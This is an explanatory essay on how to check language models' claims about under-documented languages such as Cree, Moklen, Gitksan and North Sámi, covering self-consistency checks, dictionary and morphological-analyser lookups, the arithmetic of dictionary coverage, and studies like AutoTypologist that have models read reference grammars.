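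The trained detectors did better, but they needed about 2,000 questions with known answers in each language and category. For an under-documented language, 2,000 verified word pairs would already make a small dictionary. Detectors trained only on English did poorly in other languages. On questions about capitals, one type of detector averaged 0.54 in Hindi, 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu.

All the questions were about facts and academic subjects, and Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are major languages with large dictionaries. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well these methods would work on invented words or rules in a language like Moklen.

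### Errors that never change

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that vary between repeated answers from those that don't. They asked models English trivia and science questions and compared each model's most likely answer with 15 more answers to the same question. If the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested error-detection methods on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

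| Check | AUROC for errors that vary | AUROC for errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between answers well but misses those that repeat, just as comparing the two verb lists catches *pākwāhk* but misses *nōhkom*. Asking the model directly whether an answer is true is less effective for varying errors but still somewhat useful for repeated ones. This method uses the probability the model assigns to "True", which carries more information than the "yes" a learner sees in a chat window.

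Across Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between answers became much rarer with size. Repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. If claims about languages follow the same pattern, checking whether a model's answers agree will miss a larger share of its errors as models grow.

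### A second model

Asking a different model may expose an error that the first model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Llama was not necessarily right on the rest, since it may have made a different mistake or varied its answers, but the disagreement would have alerted the user to a possible error.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector, which combines signals from inside both models. A detector that used only Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.825 on that model's repeated errors on science questions. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the score to 0.879, and adding Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, instead raised it to 0.869. The size of the second model seems to have mattered more than whether it came from another family. Like the detectors in Datta and colleagues' study, this one needs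 labelled examples and access to the models' internal activity, which a chatbot user doesn't have.

Hosseini and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both able to search the web, judged whether Persian idioms from the six models were correct, real but wrong for the meaning, or invented. On the idioms that GPT-4.1 had produced from definitions, its own judgements matched native speakers' 70.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for Gemini. On GPT-4.1's translations of English idioms, the figures were 76.0% and 79.0%.

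Gemini, the outside judge, did slightly better than GPT-4.1, but it also did better on every other model's idioms, so its advantage may have nothing to do with independence. When the idioms came from weaker models, GPT-4.1 often mistook invented idioms for real ones that had been given the wrong meaning. Gemini made this mistake less often, but the researchers still advise against replacing expert human judges with models.

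Two models are more likely to share errors about a language that neither has learned well. If both default to the most common grammatical pattern, as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 tended to, they may agree that a language lacks articles only because they share that default.

### Uses of self-checking

Self-checking takes little effort and needs no reference data, which makes it attractive for languages that have little. It can help an editor decide what to check first. With a thousand machine-made word pairs and a few hours of a speaker's time, an editor could start with the pairs that change meaning between requests, fail back-translation or get different answers from two models. The pairs that pass would still need checking, and some of the flagged pairs will be correct, as *mīcisow* was.

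The same reasoning applies to challenging the model. If it withdraws a claim when the user asks "Are you sure?", the withdrawal is evidence against the claim only to the extent that the model withdraws false claims more often than true ones.

None of these studies measures both a and b for claims about an under-documented language, but anyone with a short, reliable word list can estimate them. The tester takes 100 recorded words with their meanings, creates 100 false pairs by swapping the meanings, and asks the model about each pair in a separate chat. For Cree, the list might pair *amisk* correctly with "beaver" and incorrectly with "time". If the model confirms 95 of the true pairs and 85 of the false ones, its "yes" is very weak evidence that a pair is correct.

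Even that test could make the model look better than it is. Words in a published list are the most likely to appear in its training data, and the words people most need to check are often missing from such lists. Subtle errors, such as a meaning borrowed from a related language, may also be harder for the model to reject than meanings swapped at random.

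## Moklen and Gitksan: checking words and morphemes against a dictionary

Checking a claim against a dictionary avoids the main weakness of asking the model again, because the dictionary's contents don't depend on what the model learned.

### A formal grammar of Moklen

Moklen is an Austronesian language of southern Thailand with fewer than 1,000 speakers, most of them over 50. It has no established written tradition and hardly appears on the internet. Linguists began documenting it thoroughly in late 2017 and produced a pilot dictionary in 2022. *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?* (Spencer and Kongborrirak, 2024) used about 1,000 basic words from that dictionary to test whether the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini could do part of a linguist's work.

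The researchers first had a program split Moklen sentences into words, always taking the longest match in the dictionary. Otherwise *maklaw*, "to speak", could be split into *ma*, "horse", and *klaw*, "to speak". The program then attached the dictionary meanings to each word. In *tichum boh pong*, "The bird is building the nest", *pong* can mean "nest" or "father", so the model had to choose the right meaning. From this material the model wrote a grammar in the format of XLE, a program that parses sentences with hand-written rules. The model then wrote XLE entries for 100 words.

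The model could look up these 100 words in the dictionary, but the grammar did not yet include them. Its task was to turn each dictionary definition into a formal XLE entry, which gives a word's part of speech and how it combines with other words. Spencer and Kongborrirak compared the entries with the dictionary by hand and judged 86 of them accurate and coherent. They do not mention any Moklen speakers among the judges or give a figure for how often the judges agreed. Some entries were incomplete. For example, the dictionary defines *data* as both "on" and "the top", but the model left out the second meaning.

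The result therefore measures how well a small model used a source it was given. The model would probably have done worse without the source. When it had to translate without reference material, it occasionally mistook Thai words for Moklen ones, because the Moklen text was in Thai script and the two vocabularies overlap. The judges also relied on the same dictionary as the model, so they would have marked an entry as accurate even if it repeated one of the dictionary's mistakes.

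The grammar correctly included nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but it wrongly gave Moklen determiners, the class that contains English "the" and "a". This is the same kind of error as a book of Cree adjectives. The model did not copy the determiners from the researchers' sample grammar of English, because the prompt for this grammar left that sample out. It may have taken them from the English definitions, the XLE manual or its training. Looking up the 100 words would not have exposed the error. The researchers noticed it because they had their own Moklen grammar, based on an unpublished sketch by Spencer.

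Spencer and Kongborrirak suggest that such errors can be useful because an unexpected category might lead a linguist to a pattern that earlier work missed. That is reasonable if the linguist then checks for the category in recorded Moklen. But when a model trained largely on English finds an English category in another language, interference from English is the more likely explanation.

### Unseen glosses in Gitksan

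Linguists who document a language spend much of their time glossing recorded sentences, and several programs now draft the glosses for them. One such program, GlossLM, was trained on glossed sentences in many languages and then trained further on the language it was to gloss. It generates each gloss piece by piece, so it can produce a label that nobody has used for that language.

In *CWoMP*, Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened in seven languages. The table's third column gives the share of GlossLM's glosses that did not occur in its training data for that language. The last column comes from a separate measurement of the correct answers.

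| Language | Training sentences | GlossLM's glosses absent from training data | Correct morphemes absent from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% | 44.6% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% | 6.4% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.31% | 4.2% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% | 6.9% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% | 4.3% |

Alper and colleagues call the unseen glosses hallucinations, and some clearly are. In a Tsez sentence that means "'I can,' he answered", GlossLM glossed the first verb as "unable". It also wrote PST.UW for a past tense that the linguists label PST.UNW. This small error would make the form hard to find in a search.

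But a gloss that is absent from the training data can still be right. Gitksan, an Indigenous language of British Columbia, had only 31 training sentences, too few to cover much of its vocabulary. GlossLM correctly glossed a Gitksan word as "police", although that label was not in those sentences. The word is a loan from English, and "police" also appeared in the translation the system received.

The last column suggests how common this situation is. In an average Gitksan test sentence, almost 45% of the correct morphemes were missing from the training data, so even a perfect system would have had to produce many glosses it had not seen. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the last column also counts familiar glosses attached to new forms. Even so, 44.84% is a poor estimate of how often GlossLM invented a meaning in Gitksan, because it more nearly measures how little of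 the language 31 sentences cover.

### Choosing from a fixed list

CWoMP, the system that Alper and colleagues built, can't produce an unlisted gloss. Its lexicon consists of morphemes from the training data, each stored as a form together with its gloss. It works in two stages:

1. An encoder turns every morpheme in the lexicon into a vector, a list of numbers. It does the same for the word to be glossed, using the sentence and, where available, the translation as context. Training brings a word's vector closer to those of its own morphemes and moves it away from the others.
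2. A decoder scores every entry in the lexicon as the possible first morpheme of the word and selects one. It then does the same for the next morpheme, and stops when it selects a special end marker.

Because each choice is a complete entry, the number of glosses always matches the number of segments. A linguist can also add an entry without retraining the system.

The restriction prevents invented labels, but not wrong ones. If the right entry is missing, the system chooses another. In a Tsez sentence describing a husband as "a rough man", CWoMP had no entry for "rough" and glossed the word as "living". It glossed the Gitksan verb for "help" as "work". In Natugu, a language of the Solomon Islands, it analysed a word meaning "were surprised" as the morphemes for "war" and "path". These mistakes are harder to notice than a made-up label because every gloss is real.

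The system also misses spelling variants. The Uspanteko word for "grandmother" is spelled *tiit'* in the training data and *tit'* in the test data, and CWoMP could not recognise the second spelling. Uspanteko was the only language in which it made clearly more errors than GlossLM.

For Gitksan, CWoMP's morpheme error rate was 0.68, so an editor would have to insert, delete or replace about two glosses for every three in the correct answer. It glossed 24.7% of whole words correctly, slightly fewer than GlossLM's 28.4%. When the researchers added all the missing morphemes from the test sentences to the lexicon, the error rate fell to 0.54 and word accuracy rose to 38.3%. This is a best case, because someone glossing new sentences would not know in advance which entries were missing.

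Putting a dictionary in a chatbot's prompt does not restrict it in the same way. In *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation*, Liang, Mawkanuli and Levow (2026) asked four models to gloss Jungar Tuvan, a Turkic variety of north-western China. Each prompt contained three similar sentences with their glosses. Adding a list of all 1,498 recorded morphemes and their meanings lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini by 1 to 5 percentage points, but raised Gemma 3 27B's by 13. A list of only the 100 most frequent morphemes lowered the accuracy of all four.

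Liang and colleagues tried only one layout, a plain list, and could not tell whether the models used the dictionary entries or were distracted by them. In the Moklen study, attaching definitions to each word of the sentence improved translation. A model may still not use a dictionary in its prompt, so someone has to check its answer against the dictionary separately.

### How a morphological analyser works

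Words are harder to look up when their form changes with grammar. A Cree dictionary lists *maskisin*, "shoe", but a learner may need to check *omaskisiniwâwa*, "their shoes". *Modeling the Noun Morphology of Plains Cree* (Snoek, Thunder and colleagues, 2014) describes an analyser that finds the stem in such forms.

The analyser is a finite-state transducer, a network of points with arrows between them. Each arrow carries a piece of a word and, in most cases, a grammatical label. The program starts at the first point and follows arrows that match the letters of the word, collecting the labels as it goes. It accepts the word only if it reaches a permitted end point when the letters run out. For *omaskisiniwâwa*, it passes through these pieces:

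| Piece | Function |
|---|---|
| *o-* | First half of "their" |
| *maskisin* | Stem, "shoe" |
| *-iwâw* | Second half of "their" |
| *-a* | Plural of an inanimate noun |

The same network also works in reverse. Given the stem and the labels for "their" and plural, it produces *omaskisiniwâwa*.

A simple network would let any prefix combine with any ending, because it has no record of the prefix when it reaches the ending. The Cree analyser therefore sets a marker, called a flag, when it passes *o-*, and later allows only endings with a matching flag. *Learning from the computational modelling of Plains Cree verbs* (Harrigan et al., 2017) explains that verbs work the same way. In the class of verbs that includes "sleep", the prefix *ni-* requires either *-n*, as in *ninipân*, "I sleep", or *-nân*, as in *ninipânân*, "we sleep". This rule should reject *Nimîcisow*, a form in the Cree learning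 book that joins *ni-* to the ending for "s/he".

A second set of rules handles sound changes. When the noun stem *atâwewikamikw-*, "store", takes the ending *-isis*, "little", the result is *acâwewikamikosis*. The *w* and the following *i* become *o*, and the *t* becomes *c*. A program that searched the word for the letters of the stem would not find them, but the analyser can undo the changes and return "store" plus a diminutive label.

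An analyser can give wrong results because of errors in its stems or rules. The Cree verb analyser accepts a form that would mean "I want to want to go and want to sleep", because it allows certain prefixes to repeat without limit. It rejected *ê-mâh-misi-nâh-nôcihikocik*, "they repeatedly have very large hunts", though the form occurs in a recorded text. Harrigan and colleagues concluded that they should loosen the rule that excluded it. A form can also be well built but unused, like some of the invented Irish words.

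*Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages* (Pirinen and Wiechetek, 2025) compared ChatGPT with GramDivvun, a grammar checker that uses hand-written rules, on 101 sentences in North Sámi, an Indigenous language of Norway, Sweden and Finland. The paper does not name the ChatGPT version. Of GramDivvun's corrections, 58% were right, compared with 17% of ChatGPT's. GramDivvun corrected 60% of the errors, and ChatGPT corrected 13%.

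ChatGPT "corrected" a phrase meaning "in this way" to *dáidnalaččat*, which is not a word and which an analyser would presumably reject. ChatGPT also replaced *mánusiid*, "manuscripts", with *mánáid*, "children", which an analyser would not reject because both are correct forms. It explained *guorosnaga*, "empty-handed", as "suddenly". GramDivvun made a different kind of mistake when it changed the unrecognised name Hijiri to Hiiri.

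Pirinen and Wiechetek propose letting a language model call on rule-based tools, much as models already use calculators. Such a system would catch *dáidnalaččat* if it treated the analyser's answer as a constraint rather than as more text in the prompt. Many languages have no analyser. *Hire a Linguist!* (2024), a study of translation with dictionaries and grammars, points out that linguists can write one from a grammar book, but that this takes time and training.

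### Checking a word step by step

Suppose a chatbot gives *sakahikan* as the Plains Cree word for "lake". An editor could check the claim as follows.

1. Normalise the spelling. Cree writers may leave long vowels unmarked, omit hyphens or shorten words, so that *tânisi*, "hello", appears as *tân'si* or *tânsi*. The editor should search for all the likely variants but keep a copy of the original. Harrigan and colleagues' analyser does this automatically, and for *sakahikan* it finds both *sakahikan*, "nail", and *sâkahikan*, "lake".

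2. Find the dialect. A form that is wrong in one community may be normal in another. Snoek and colleagues label dialect forms in their analyser so that each community can decide which ones its spellchecker accepts. A neighbouring dialect may need an analyser of its own. Dacanay (2024) adapted the Plains Cree one for Woods Cree, which required changes to the endings and grammatical categories. If the chatbot said only "Cree", the editor has to check more than one dialect or ask which one it meant.

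3. Look up the stem. The online dictionary *itwêwina* contains more than twenty thousand Cree entries, according to *Towards a morphologically intelligent and user-friendly on-line dictionary of Plains Cree* (2025). It has entries for both "nail" and "lake".

4. Run the analyser. It shows whether the stem can take the prefixes and endings in the claimed form. *Sakahikan* has none, so this step adds nothing here. For a word like *omaskisiniwâwa*, the editor would run the analyser before opening the dictionary, because it supplies the stem to look up.

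5. Compare the meaning. The dictionary gives "lake" for *sâkahikan* and "nail" for *sakahikan*. The editor should read the whole entry, since a claim may match its second sense, as with Moklen *data*. A program that looks for identical English words would reject "path" for a word that the dictionary defines as "trail".

6. Find an attested example. Arppe, Schmirler and colleagues (2019), in *A Morphosyntactically Tagged Corpus for Plains Cree*, describe a searchable collection of stories, speeches and conversations from the late 20th century. It shows each word in its sentence, which helps when a dictionary gives only a one-word translation. At about 80,000 Cree words, it is too small for a word's absence to mean much.

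7. Record the verdict. In this case, the dictionary supports the claim if the writer left long vowels unmarked, and contradicts it if the spelling is supposed to be standard. The record should include that condition, the original spelling, the dialect and the sources consulted. Otherwise the next editor may see "supported" and print the word for "nail".

Steps 1 and 5 are the easiest to skip, and each helps prevent the other's errors. If spellings are matched loosely, the search misses fewer real words but also returns words with other meanings, which can only be ruled out by comparing meanings.

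### When the dictionary has no entry

When a form is missing, the chance that it is fabricated depends on two numbers: the share of the model's forms that are fabricated, f, and the share of real words that the dictionary contains, c. If the dictionary contains no fabricated forms, the probability that a missing form is fabricated is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

Suppose a model produces 1,000 forms, of which 300 are fabricated and 700 are real. A dictionary with 90% coverage lacks 70 of the real ones. The editor then has 370 missing forms, and 300 of them, or 81%, are fabricated. With a less complete dictionary, the result changes quickly:

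| Coverage of real words | Fabricated forms missing | Real forms missing | Probability that a missing form is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 7 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 300 | 70 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 300 | 350 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 300 | 560 | 0.35 |

If a dictionary covers 50% of a language's real words, an editor who deletes every form missing from it will delete more real words than invented ones. To be 95% sure that a missing form is fabricated, the editor would need a dictionary with almost 98% coverage. With a better model, a form's absence from the dictionary is weaker evidence of fabrication, because fewer of the missing forms are invented. If only 10% of the model's forms are fabricated, the probability that a missing form is fabricated falls from 0.81 to 0.53 at 90% coverage.

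The relevant measure of coverage is the share of the language's real words on the requested subject that the dictionary contains. A dictionary of 1,000 basic words may include nearly everything in a beginner's list of body parts and family members, but very little of a list of fish. An editor can estimate coverage by collecting words on the same subject from recordings that the dictionary's compilers did not use, and counting how many have entries.

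A second dictionary helps if it records different words. Two dictionaries that each contain half of the real words, chosen independently, would together miss a quarter of them, and the probability that a form missing from both is fabricated would be 0.63. Dictionaries often share sources and favour the same common words, so the gain is usually smaller. An analyser also helps by finding entries for inflected forms that a headword search would miss.

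The calculation covers only forms missing from the dictionary. A search for the form alone would not catch the error in one learning book that translated *amisk*, the Cree word for "beaver", as "time". Suppose the 300 bad answers consist of 200 invented forms and 100 real words with wrong meanings. A dictionary with 90% coverage would contain 630 of the 700 correct words and 90 of the 100 mistranslated ones. One in eight of the 720 words that passed would therefore have the wrong meaning.

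This proportion could be much higher for models that borrow from related languages or, like CWoMP, choose from a list of real morphemes. Such systems produce few impossible forms, so most of their errors concern meaning, and checking only whether the words exist would make them look nearly perfect.

### Questions for speakers and field linguists

Speakers can often answer questions that a dictionary leaves unanswered. They may know a word that the dictionary lacks, or know that people use it only in the next village. They can judge whether a newly formed word is acceptable, which no record of past usage can determine. When a spelling doesn't mark vowel length, as in *sakahikan*, a speaker can say which vowel is long.

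A fieldworker can test the model's suggestion that *dorvik* means houseboat by showing speakers a picture of a houseboat and asking what they call it. If several speakers give another word, or say that they have none, that is better evidence than a yes or no answer to whether *dorvik* is the right word.

Field linguists can also judge the quality of an attestation. A transcript may contain slips of the tongue and words that the speaker did not finish. Two of the researchers on the Plains Cree corpus checked the analyser's results for 18,646 different word forms, correcting and adding analyses by hand, but 437 forms still had no analysis. Some were speech errors or fragments, and others had stems that the researchers could not identify with confidence without a translation. A program that treated every string in the transcripts as attested would count all 437 as words.

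Speakers may disagree, because each knows only part of what people say. When Snoek and colleagues built the noun analyser, they generated about sixty forms for each noun and added only those that speakers and specialists approved. Some speakers called *atimohk*, "on the dog", impossible or implausible, although it combines *atim*, "dog", with a regular location ending. But *atimohk* is also the location form of Atim, the name of an island in northern Saskatchewan, and is used that way. The researchers therefore kept *atimohk* for the island and left the ordinary noun "dog" out of the group that takes the ending.

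## Twenty-five reference grammars: checking claims about grammar against the text

A dictionary can show that *amisk* means "beaver", but not whether Cree has adjectives or Moklen has determiners. Checking such claims means reading a reference grammar, which may run to hundreds of pages and use terms its author chose for that language. Models can now do some of this reading, and they answer better with the book. But they still misread it often enough that even claims with page references need checking.

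### Grambank's three codes

Grambank is a database in which linguists use published descriptions to answer the same 195 questions about each language. It covers 2,467 languages and dialects (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023, *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*), with far fewer gaps than WALS.

One question asks whether a language has definite or specific articles. The difficulty is telling an article from a demonstrative such as "that", because demonstratives can develop into articles. Grambank's *Feature GB020* counts a marker as an article if it can express definiteness without also indicating where something is. Coders choose between three answers:

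| Code | When to use it | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (present) | The language has such a marker | 824 |
| 0 (absent) | An otherwise comprehensive grammar mentions no definite article, and the coder finds none in its examples or texts | 1,374 |
| ? (not known) | The grammar has too little analysis to decide | 205 |

Aiton, a Tai language of Assam, gets a 1. In *mə nan a māt nɛ wā*, "Then the minister said", the article *nɛ* follows the word for "minister".

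Grambank features are often coded 0 (absent) because the grammar doesn't mention them, much as a word is marked "not found" because it isn't in a dictionary. This is allowed only if the grammar is otherwise comprehensive, so a short sketch that never mentions articles would get a "?". In *言語記述・比較研究のための LLMベンチマークの自動生成*, a Japanese paper on generating tests for models from linguistic databases, Murawaki (2026) reports that 18% of all Grambank codes are "?".

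### How AutoTypologist reads a grammar

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues presented AutoTypologist, a system in which a language model answers Grambank's questions by consulting reference grammars. They used 25 openly licensed grammars from 14 language families. They divided each book into passages of up to about 1,000 words, had GPT-5.4 mini summarise each passage, and stored the glossed examples separately. Trained linguists corrected the extraction errors by hand.

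For each question, the system works through five stages:

1. It reads the table of contents, the summaries and the counts of each gloss label, and plans where to look.
2. It retrieves the chosen sections in full and notes what the grammar's author claims. It also searches the glossed examples, for instance by counting how often a label such as DEF occurs.
3. It then has up to ten rounds to fill gaps. In each round, the model reviews its evidence and either chooses another search or stops.
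4. Throughout, it records each finding as a one-sentence claim, with its source, a confidence score and a note of whether it supports or contradicts the proposed answer.
5. It writes a conclusion, and the same model audits it under a separate prompt. The auditor can uphold, weaken or overturn the conclusion and change the confidence score.

A person can trace each claim to a passage or example, which makes the claims much easier to check than those in a closed-book answer. The link identifies the passage the model used but doesn't show whether the model interpreted it correctly.

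### Scores with and without the book

The researchers compared the system's answers with Grambank's codes using a measure called F1. Suppose a language has 40 of the features in question, and a model answers "present" 50 times, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and its recall is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

A model gets a separate F1 for each code. Weighted F1 averages these scores according to how often the experts used each code, while macro F1 counts every code equally, so a model that handles the rare codes badly will have a much lower macro score. The table gives the scores out of 100.

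| Model | Glossed examples only, weighted F1 | Grammar text, weighted F1 | Grammar text, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 55.9 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.4 | 60.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.5 | 69.1 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.5 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.8 | 70.7 | 59.2 |

The majority baseline had a weighted F1 of 62.5. Every model scored lower in closed-book answers than with glossed examples. Three of the five closed-book scores therefore fell below the baseline, and the other two could have beaten it by at most two points. This fits the WALS results, in which older models also did worse than the baseline.

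When given the grammar text, the three stronger models scored about seven or eight points above the baseline, but the two smaller ones stayed below it. The baseline may also be too easy to beat. For several features the most common code is "?", which is probably a poor guess for a language with a full grammar. A baseline that always chose between "present" and "absent" might score higher.

Adding the glossed examples to the grammar text did not reliably help any model, and it lowered the scores of the two smallest by between five and eight points. The paper's significance tests confirm that four models did better with grammar text than with examples alone. For Qwen3.6-27B, however, the difference is −0.8 points in the significance test and +6.9 in the main results. The scores for individual languages agree with the main results, so the mistake is probably in the test.

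Murawaki measured more directly how much a source helps, using 200 Grambank questions about 38 languages, most of them little known. Each model answered every question once from memory and once with an excerpt from the publication that Grambank cites. With the excerpts, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.5%, and Qwen3-30B's from 52.5% to 63.0%. Always answering "absent" would have scored 63.5%.

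These scores probably understate what the models could do with a good excerpt. A program matched the cited page numbers to the PDF files, so some excerpts may have come from the wrong page. The instructions also allowed the answer "?", although Murawaki had removed every question for which it was correct, so that answer always counted as wrong. Even so, both studies found that giving the models a source improved their answers but left many errors.

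### The same-model audit

An auditor with access to the evidence has an advantage over a chatbot that only reconsiders its own answer, because it can check the conclusion against the grammar. Yang and colleagues estimated the audit's effect by running three models with and without it on one language, Aguaruna, spoken in Peru. The models had the grammar text but not the separate glossed examples.

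| Model | Weighted F1 without audit | Weighted F1 with audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.6 | 61.1 |

All three scores rose, but this is weak evidence. On 195 questions, 2.5 points is about five answers, and another language might give a different result. The Qwen figures also conflict with the paper's results by language, where the model scores 0.80 on absent features and 0.75 on present ones with the Aguaruna grammar. Both are too high for a weighted average of 61. The experiment also didn't include an audit without evidence, so it can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of asking again.

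The audit is also limited, because its prompt tells the model to try to disprove the conclusion using only the evidence already listed. If the search missed the relevant section, the audit can't find it.

This happened with Japhug, a Sino-Tibetan language of China. The question was whether Japhug has a productive way to turn a verb into a noun for the person or thing acted on, as English makes "employee" from "employ". The grammar describes the relevant forms as "object participles", but Qwen3.6-27B searched for "object nominal patient derivation" and kept returning to the section on nominal derivations. After ten rounds, it answered "absent", with a confidence of 0.10.

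The auditor overturned the conclusion, but for the wrong reason. It objected that the evidence mentioned productive compounds of an object and a verb, which the question was not about. The audit did not find the correct analysis, but it was still useful because the system flagged the answer for human review.

### Deliberately false universals

AutoTypologist can also test claims about languages in general. Yang and colleagues chose ten universals that the linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed in 1963 and wrote a false counterpart to each. For example, one universal is that the subject almost always comes before the object in a language's dominant word order, and the false version puts the object first. Three models searched for evidence in ten languages. The table gives the average number of languages they counted for and against a claim when given both the grammar text and the glossed examples.

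| Model | Greenberg's universals: for / against | False versions: for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.33 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 5.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.73 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 5.27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.47 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.83 |

For the remaining languages, the models answered that the rule did not apply or that there was not enough evidence. GPT-5.4 mini answered that there was not enough evidence for about eight languages in ten. That makes it safer than the others but not very useful, since Gemma and Qwen gave a definite answer for most of the languages using the same grammars.

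The models rarely accepted a false universal when they had the grammar text. Gemma counted an average of 1.13 languages in favour of each false claim when it had only glossed examples, compared with 0.07 when it had only the text. The grammars' explanations apparently helped it reject claims that it might otherwise have read into the examples.

But these false claims were fairly easy to reject. Greenberg's universals are famous, and a model that has memorized the original can reject its reverse without using the grammars. The false versions also contradict what most languages do, so a model can reject them by relying on the usual pattern. A harder test would use a rule that holds in most languages but not in the one under examination, because the usual pattern would then give the wrong answer.

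The system also rejected a true claim. Greenberg proposed that if verbs mark person and number, or gender, they always have categories of tense or mood. Qwen3.6-27B found five languages that supported this and one apparent exception, Ik, a language of Uganda, and classified the claim as false with a confidence of 0.95. According to Yang and colleagues, the model had wrongly required a dedicated or obligatory set of tense forms, and had followed a plan to read sections on sounds instead of verbs.

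### A real passage, wrongly read

To see how such mistakes arise, Yang and colleagues compared the grammars with 180 answers that disagreed with Grambank. They describe several types of error but do not report how common each was. In two of their examples, the model found forms that exist in the language but gave them the wrong grammatical role.

The first example comes from Papuan Malay. Grambank's feature GB520 records whether a language can mark aspect with a separate word that doesn't inflect (an "auxiliary particle"). Aspect is how an event unfolds, for example whether it is finished or still going on. The model labelled the feature "present" and cited *suda*, *masi* and *blum*, which mean roughly "already", "still" and "not yet".

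The Papuan Malay grammar classifies all three words as adverbs. They indicate something about how an event unfolds, but so does "already" in "I have already eaten", which English grammars usually call an adverb. Grambank's question is about "dedicated, productive and obligatory marking", and the passages the model retrieved did not show that the words met this standard. The model treated the words' meaning as proof that they marked a grammatical category.

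Linguists could reasonably disagree about how to classify these words, and calling them aspect particles might describe the same sentences just as accurately. The model's answer could have included both the grammar's classification of them as adverbs and their resemblance to aspect markers. It left out the grammar's classification, so a reader who trusted the citation would believe that the grammar supported the claim.

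The Chácobo error is more clear-cut. Chácobo, a language of Bolivia, has a marker *=wa* that attaches to the subject of a transitive verb, a verb that takes an object. This is case marking, which shows a noun's role in the sentence. But the question was about agreement, in which the verb carries a marker for its subject, like the *-s* in "she sings".

The model treated *=wa* as a prefix or similar element that attached to the verb and marked the subject. This mistake can arise when the marker comes immediately before the verb, as in the English illustration "boy=wa caught fish", where *=wa* belongs to "boy". A reader can check this by finding sentences in which other words separate the subject from the verb and seeing which of the two *=wa* stays with.

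Both errors could come with genuine page references, correctly spelled words and accurate translations. A check that only confirmed that *=wa* occurs in the grammar would pass the claim. Such a check is like looking up *amisk* in a Cree dictionary without reading the definition.

### "Not known" becomes "absent"

The system was particularly poor at recognising when a grammar leaves a question open. Yang and colleagues sorted the errors that Qwen3.6-27B made with access to the grammars:

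| Grambank's code | Wrong answer "absent" | Wrong answer "present" | Wrong answer "not known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Present | 66.4% | – | 31.4% |
| Not known | 67.2% | 30.8% | – |

The percentages are shares of the errors in each row, and a few errors involved other codes. When the experts had answered "not known" and the model disagreed, it said "absent" about two thirds of the time. The model seldom got these cases right. With the grammar text, its F1 for individual languages averaged about 0.81 for "absent", 0.63 for "present" and 0.15 for "not known". Its F1 for "not known" was zero in 8 of the 24 languages where the experts had used that code.

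The prompts may encourage this. Under one, the model must treat a count of zero as strong evidence that a category is absent, and another allows "?" only when the evidence can't distinguish between the other codes. A count of zero is informative for Japhug, with 5,517 glossed examples, but the Ik grammar supplied only 103, so few that many ordinary constructions could be missing. Grambank's own rule for articles is stricter, since a coder may treat unmentioned articles as absent only if the grammar is comprehensive.

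Some answers counted as errors may be correct, because Grambank's coders and AutoTypologist did not always use the same source. For Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, the coders used a grammar sketch from 2016, while the model used the full grammar of 2022. If the sketch left a question open and the later book answered it, a correct answer from the model would be counted as an error. The sources also differed for Moloko and Karbi, and the model scored lowest on "present" features in these three languages. For Karbi, the model's source described a particular variety, Amri Karbi. The checks on the 180 disagreements don't include a count of cases in which the database was out of date.

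### Using an explanation and finding one

AutoTypologist has to find the right passage and then interpret it, so a wrong answer may come from either step. In an earlier paper, *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested interpretation alone. They hid a word in each of 19,612 glossed examples from 18 reference grammars and asked models to choose it from four options. One example is the Ulwa sentence *Mï anmapïna*, "It will be good", which comes from the grammar's explanation of how adjectives can take verb-like endings.

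The first version of the test gave the models only the sentence. Later versions added the glosses, then the grammar's explanation of the point at issue, and finally the English translation. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 families. Adding linguistic information improved every model's performance.

LingGym therefore suggests that models can use a description when given the relevant paragraph. It does not test whether they would find that paragraph, and the four answer options prevent most of the errors possible in a free answer. The English translation can also reveal the hidden word, because the researchers could not reliably remove the word's meaning from it. For example, "It will be good" is a strong hint when the answer is the word for "good".

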